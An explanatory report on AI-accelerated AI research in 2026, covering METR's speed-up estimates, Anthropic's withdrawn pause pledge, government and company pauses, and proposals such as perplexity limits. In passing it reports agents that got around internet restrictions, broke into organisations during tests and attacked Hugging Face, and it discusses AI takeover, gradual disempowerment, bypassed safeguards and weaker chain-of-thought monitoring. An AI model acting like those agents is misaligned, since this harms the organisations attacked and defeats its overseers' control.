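METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-fold increase as 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index.

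That interval understates the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with different analysis choices, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

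METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI by itself made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in August, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests. The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a line from the private version, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been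 more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic has a formal threshold for such speed-ups. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

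Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loop in which AI speeds up AI development is not yet self-sustaining. To be self-sustaining, it would have to keep speeding up without extra people or chips, and Anthropic has been adding both. A company that doubled its speed once and stayed there would not meet that standard. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, although it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

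One more alarmed reader, thezvi, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He points out that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in one model's documentation and about 1.7 in a later one, before METR arrived at 1.9. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the rise across the three figures does not track the pace at three separate dates. On public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise little change.

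METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it did not have much confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that explaining the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. The concern is reasonable, since publishing the methods could make everyone go faster, but withholding this information also means that a private company decides how much the public learns about whether the loop is speeding up.

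### Could a company stay out of the loop?

Anthropic's managers chose to use Claude to build Claude. They could have kept people in charge of more of the research, limited the computing power agents could use for it, or spent more of Claude's time on safety. By METR's estimates, a company that gave up AI help altogether would fall four or five months behind over a year if its rivals kept using AI and benefited as much as Anthropic. That delay would be serious in an industry where new models bring in most of the revenue. Limiting only the most autonomous work would currently set a company back much less, because AI still mainly assists people.

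No leading developer is known to have stopped using AI to help build AI, so there is no example of what would happen to one that did. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that developers continue despite the danger because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible companies. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Evan Hubinger, who also works on safety at Anthropic, was most worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had thought. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, evidently thought researchers had a choice, since he asked them whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

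Anthropic has also presented the loop to investors as part of its business. The filing for its share sale says that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Six days after the shares began trading, Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, because AI might improve faster than people could control or adjust to it. He did not say what the limits should be, although others have proposed speed limits. A company can benefit from a process and still want to restrain it, but investors who bought the shares because Claude speeds up its successor would have a reason to oppose strict limits.

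### The handover dispute

Amodei was replying to a wider accusation that people at Anthropic want a handover, in which people give decisions to AI systems, by design or by habit, until they can no longer take them back. Altman had attacked the idea earlier in November, saying that if curing cancer meant people had to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future", this was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to Anthropic's progress on a famous mathematics problem by writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

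Three days later, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give some of its decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes the reported view as a belief that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios relied mostly on unnamed sources. It also cited a product slide from several years earlier that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, called the idea "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

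Amodei replied the same day, and NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his reply in full. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, and said people should not give up self-determination even if it were true. He thought automation was often desirable for narrower tasks than governing, such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software.

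Amodei's earlier remarks give critics some grounds for suspicion. The Straits Times reports that in late 2024 he expected AI systems to become "the leaders" and give orders to people or other AI systems. In February 2026 he told the New York Times that in cases where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He did not address either remark in his reply. The first is a prediction, and people often predict things they don't want. The second expresses a wish, but it could refer to tasks such as driving, where a machine might save lives without governing anyone. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. These remarks don't amount to a plan to give AI political power, but "turn it over" is a loose phrase for someone who wants voters to keep control.

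Amodei made a better point when he accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Altman warns against handing over control while OpenAI tries to build an automated AI researcher, and he and Wang both run efforts to make models better at working alone. Altman does at least recognise the difficulty. Business Today reports that he thinks companies must plan for competitive pressure and for accidental and intentional transfers of control.

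The line between tasks and government is also harder to draw than Amodei suggests. A minister might let an AI system sort applications for benefits, then recommend decisions, and then draft the policy. If nobody left in the ministry could check its reasoning, the system would in effect make many of the decisions the minister signed. AI research raises the same problem. Amodei calls it a task, but the people who do it also help decide what future systems will be like.

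The news-tracking site PULSE records that the online magazine The Argument published an article titled *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* in September 2026. Taken literally, the title is an extreme form of the strategy view, in which developers would lose control on purpose. The public record supports part of this, since companies openly plan to give AI systems more of their research and know that doing so may make the results harder to supervise. But companies can plan to delegate research without planning to lose the ability to take it back, and Amodei has said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

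### Losing control one step at a time

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described how control could pass to AI without anyone planning it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but much of their influence comes from how little can happen without their cooperation.

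If AI systems can do most of this work more cheaply, each employer, government and individual has a reason to let them, and those who refuse fall behind. Workers lose bargaining power as companies need fewer of them. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to citizens, as often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. People may also spend more time with AI-generated books, films and companions. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. For example, rich automated companies could lobby for rules that favour them and pay for media that make those rules popular.

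This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked. The argument therefore extends the competition view from a few laboratories to the whole of society, and the process it describes resembles Winner's idea of drift.

Critics reply that people with loyal and very capable AI advisers would see the danger coming and ask how to avoid it. This is a good objection to the idea that society would lose control without noticing, but a weaker one to the argument about competition. A company that knows automation is weakening human influence might still lose customers if it employed more people. Good advice would help most if people also used it to agree on common rules.

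Another objection is that people can keep influence without working, as pensioners and shareholders do. If people owned the automated companies, they would receive the profits and could appoint the managers. But governments would have to keep protecting people's property after they stopped needing people's labour, and those who own little now would start with little influence. Norway is a hopeful example because it stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, though, so a country that waits until its revenue no longer depends on citizens may find such institutions harder to build.

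Some researchers think AI is more likely to put a few people in control than to leave nobody in control. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that leaders could use AI systems to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they now need. In both cases people lose bargaining power, but in a coup identifiable people gain from it. A coup may also be easier to prevent, since a law can forbid officials to make military AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, while no single law covers the millions of small decisions to automate that could leave nobody in control.

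The theory is difficult to test because each step can look harmless and no single date marks the loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence over the economy, culture and government, and they suggest limiting AI's role in some important decisions. Both would be difficult, and the measurements could be ambiguous. A fall in workers' share of income, for example, might mean that people had lost influence or that they had chosen to work less and live on their investments.

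A smaller and clearer test is whether AI companies could still do their work if they switched their AI systems off for a month. Anthropic could probably manage it in 2026, though slowly, because many of its engineers wrote most of their own code until 2025. It would be harder in a few years if those engineers had left and their successors had only ever supervised Claude's coding.

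## Promises to pause and models that were stopped

Some AI companies have promised to stop if they can't make their models safe enough. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work several times, and the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. These stops are better evidence than the promises about whether a company can hold back and what it gives up by doing so.

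### Anthropic's pledge of 2023

Six months after the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause training or delay releasing a model whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to make them safe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

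Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the levels of precaution in biology laboratories, which resemble those set out at Asilomar. Models with more dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power (the computing used to train it, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level, so that a model could pass the warning point just after one test and still be below that level at the next. If the safeguards weren't ready when the warning came, Anthropic would stop training until they were, unless it found that the test had been too cautious.

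Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic later widened this exception. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI reserved a similar right in its safety framework in April 2025.

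In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. There is no public record of the company pausing training under its pledge, which lasted 29 months.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which left out the pledge. The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the competition view that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

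In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

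But rivals had not yet forced Anthropic to do anything. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it had introduced its third level of safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Both may have led the company to expect that the pledge would become harder to keep, but its leaders chose to withdraw it before that happened.

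Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, list three options that Anthropic had: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer the third option as the most honest. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. They also suggest commitments that would have placed little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it released models above a certain capability.

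Other critics were harsher. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Anthropic followed its own procedure, since the 2023 policy allowed the board to approve changes. But a promise to stop when safeguards fall short matters most when safeguards are hard to build, and Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because of that difficulty. Its long-term computing commitments also left it less able to afford a pause, although it had promised to plan its finances for one.

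Version 3.0 still promises some delays, but only for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has the lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic promises no delay in a close race with careless rivals. This is sensible in an assurance game, but it leaves out the situation in which a pause might be most needed.

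### The government takes two models offline

In June 2026 Anthropic's newest products were two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 was unusually good at exploiting weaknesses in software, so only selected organisations could use it. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it suspended both models for all customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the shutdown came late the same evening. Anthropic's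 older models stayed available.

The government did not publish the directive, but an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Just Security, a legal commentary site, notes that the department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that export chips to China.

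This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It may also have stretched the law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it, and Tech Policy Press describes the government's authority as unsettled.

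Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers, said it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Because the government never published its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the danger was serious.

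On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the company had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with officials on the release of future models.

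Officials who had declared a race with China kept one of their country's most capable models off the market for almost three weeks. They also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI complied but objected to the practice. Neither company appears to have thought it could refuse. This is good evidence of public control over releases, though a few officials exercised that control, not citizens or legislators. It doesn't show that the government could stop training, because the order covered only the use of two finished models.

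### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered models that OpenAI was preparing for release and applied to their reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

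OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It later said that it had done this "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how large the cost was or how long the pause lasted. It was arguing for shared safety standards at the time, so it had a reason to stress the cost. It also complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI therefore paused despite facing the problem that the competition view describes.

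On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shelving a model just before release is harder commercially than postponing its training, because the company has already spent most of the money and only has to start selling. OpenAI was also seeking new investment at the time. But releasing an agent that might exceed its instructions could have driven customers away or led to lawsuits, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

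### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed model

Anthropic stopped some work over the same summer, after disclosing in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused training in the riskier simulated environments where models practise tasks. By 1 September most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, though not all of the high-risk work.

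Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Anthropic revealed it only after most of the training had restarted, so outsiders could not check the pause while it lasted and competitors had little chance to respond.

In late November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay moves pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said he wanted time to strengthen security and to make the model's behaviour fit human intentions more closely.

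Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He distinguished a pause from slowing down enough to proceed safely. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This resembles the 2023 pledge, but lacks the tests that outsiders could have used to predict a stop.

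The November delay went beyond what version 3.0 required, since Anthropic's competitors were close behind and had not agreed to wait. The company has therefore paused more since it dropped the pledge than it is known to have done while the pledge was in force. This may be because the models have become more dangerous, or because a company finds it easier to pause when it can choose the length and terms.

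| Stop in 2026 | Who decided | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Known cost | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department; Anthropic cut off all users | Reported way around safeguards | Use of both models | 19 days; two weeks for some Mythos 5 users | No figure | Use of older models |
| OpenAI's training, August | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | No figure | Existing products |
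| OpenAI's training and tests, September | OpenAI | Agent got around internet restrictions | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI gave no length | "Real competitive cost", no figure | Existing products |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Researchers' safety concerns | Public release | Open-ended | No figure | Existing products |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer | Anthropic | Break-ins during tests | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks; longer for some work | No figure | Other training and sales |
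| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic | No particular incident | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Not yet known | Sales and work on existing models |

### How much does a short delay cost?

None of the companies has published what a short delay would cost, but a rough calculation shows that it depends on whether customers wait or switch to a rival. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add $20 billion a year to its revenue. A six-week delay would then postpone about $2.3 billion of sales, less than 3% of the $81 billion a year that the company was earning in October. But if the delay led customers to take a tenth of that $81 billion to a rival for a year, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion.

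Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. One day's trading is weak evidence, because his long essay also discussed regulation and the shares may have risen for unrelated reasons. Still, the rise makes it harder to claim that announcing a delay will always make a listed company's share price collapse.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. Outsiders don't know whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

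### Did rivals gain ground?

Public measures show no clear loss of competitive position from any of the stops, but those measures weren't designed to detect one. Anthropic's revenue in October was running at about two and a half times its average rate in the first half of the year, so the June shutdown did no obvious lasting damage. But revenue can grow while a company loses market share, and there seem to be no public market-share figures that isolate the 19 days of the shutdown.

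METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that included the months when Anthropic paused some of its training. The pauses evidently did not cancel out the acceleration. But METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own earlier pace, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been further ahead of OpenAI without the pauses.

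A change in Anthropic's pricing is the closest thing to evidence that rivals gained ground. The company was short of computing power and had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but in July it kept the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. This shows that customers had an alternative, but nothing connects it to the shutdown. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back its training efforts. Competition for customers can therefore slow the next model as well as speed it up, since the same chips are used to serve customers and train models.

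The timing makes comparison harder because OpenAI and Anthropic probably had some training on hold at the same time in August, though they had not agreed to pause together. Each would have lost less ground to the other than if it had stopped alone.

### Longer stops and wider ones

These cases show that people can stop frontier AI, at least for a few weeks and in a single company. In each case identifiable people made the decision, work stopped, and the company survived. The cases also count against the usual excuse that any delay would be ruinous. Amodei was willing to give up six weeks, which he called "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the seven months by which Epoch AI judged Chinese models to be behind.

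A pause of six months or a year would test Anthropic differently from a short one, because the company depends on recent models for most of its revenue and would still have to pay its computing bills. A rival that ignored a two-week pause would also have more reason to exploit a six-month one. The harm to the company would probably grow faster than the length of the pause, but none of the 2026 cases lasted long enough for anyone to measure how much faster.

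These decisions provide even less evidence about an industry-wide stop. Most applied to one company, which kept selling its other models while its competitors carried on. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A common pause would avoid this only if companies could check on one another, but outsiders mostly learned about the pauses of 2026 from the companies themselves.

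Anthropic's November delay should be easier to check, because the company announced it in advance and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. That decision will be harder than the one to delay for the first six weeks, particularly if a competitor has released a better model by then.

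## The dispute over pacing the frontier, September to December 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused separately, each on its own terms. In September their chief executives began to argue that the whole industry should slow down under common rules. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether the two companies needed anyone else's help to slow down.

### From a staff letter to a White House accord

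Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Amodei linked to it when he used the phrase. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were not acting responsibly. He had previously worked at OpenAI, according to the Hindustan Times.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

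Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent it could be verified. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

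According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported giving evaluators access. Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was right. Altman also said OpenAI would "melt" its chips if humanity's survival required it, but this commits the company to nothing until someone defines the circumstances.

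American officials were hostile to the companies' request for regulation. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vice-President JD Vance said the request felt like "a bit of a trojan horse", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. Trump added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. His administration had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June, which supported his claim. In late September China agreed to talks with the United States and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government offered to slow development.

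On 29 September, about two weeks after dismissing guardrails, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives a company little protection against a rival that signs and then ignores it.

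### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which turned the general request into an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before they start training it, use it internally or release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
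- A government body, or a third party it had authorised, would test and audit models. Officials could block training and internal use as well as release.
- Embedded evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- A much more capable model could not help improve the next generation until 60 to 90 days had passed, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capability, and officials could stop a company that fell short.

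Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It is delaying its next model and trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can work on improving its successors, though the model may do safety research during the wait. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. The pause has had little effect on Anthropic so far because the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in the month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

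The proposed wait would slow research slightly now and more later. If a new model made research 10% faster than the previous model does, a company would lose a little over one day's progress by waiting 14 days and about eight days' progress by waiting 90. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose seven days and 45 days respectively. Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor is apt, because the restraint grows as AI does more of the work.

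But the rule limits how often one generation can help build the next, not how much each generation improves. A 60-day wait would still allow about six generations a year if training took no time. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposal would let the industry "get dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

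### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal in an essay on OpenAI's website the same day. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match what people want, if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

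Altman expects the difficulty of monitoring and aligning models to limit progress in the near term, but he thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he described this as a high-level idea and said that "the details will matter a lot". The essay's main detail is that developers should set the thresholds using perplexity, alongside other tests.

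A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each correct one, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower scores are better. Log-perplexity is the loss that OpenAI's researchers studied in their 2020 work on scaling.

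OpenAI's chief scientist made the detailed case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the company's scores on text it had kept out of training. The two middle columns below are calculated from those scores, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
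|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Major results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki thinks AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models better, for instance by building a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning. He did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports.

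A perplexity limit has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it would also cover models that become stronger through better training methods rather than more chips. Developers can estimate a large model's loss from smaller ones, so they would know roughly when they were about to cross the limit.

### What perplexity misses

Perplexity measures only pretraining. Since 2023, models have gained much of their ability from later training and from reasoning at length before they answer, neither of which lowers the score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

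Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Developers split text into tokens differently and test on different text, and a company could lower its score by training on material that resembles the test. Microsoft was able to publish a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might need to measure prediction per byte of text instead.

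Mint's *Explained* lists two more weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. The lowest possible score is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller drops in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence, so regulators would find a limit both harder to choose and more important to get right.

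A model with a better perplexity score isn't always more accurate. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a 45% chance and a wrong one 55%. It never ranks the correct token first, yet its log-perplexity is 0.80. A second model gives the correct token a 90% chance nine times out of ten and a 0.01% chance the tenth time. It is usually right, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 1.02, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

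Next-token prediction also can't be used to set a limit relative to human ability. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, even small language models predicted the next token better than people did. By this measure, AI had passed people by 2022, long before anyone would have called it superintelligent.

Perplexity could still help warn of trouble if each company tracked it across its own models. thezvi thought securities law might keep Anthropic from publishing its scores until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale was due to end. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since published the scores, and that models with lower perplexity tend to do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

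### "You guys are the frontier"

David Sacks had answered Amodei the day after Amodei's first essay appeared. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Townhall (2026) prints most of Sacks's argument, which is roughly as follows.

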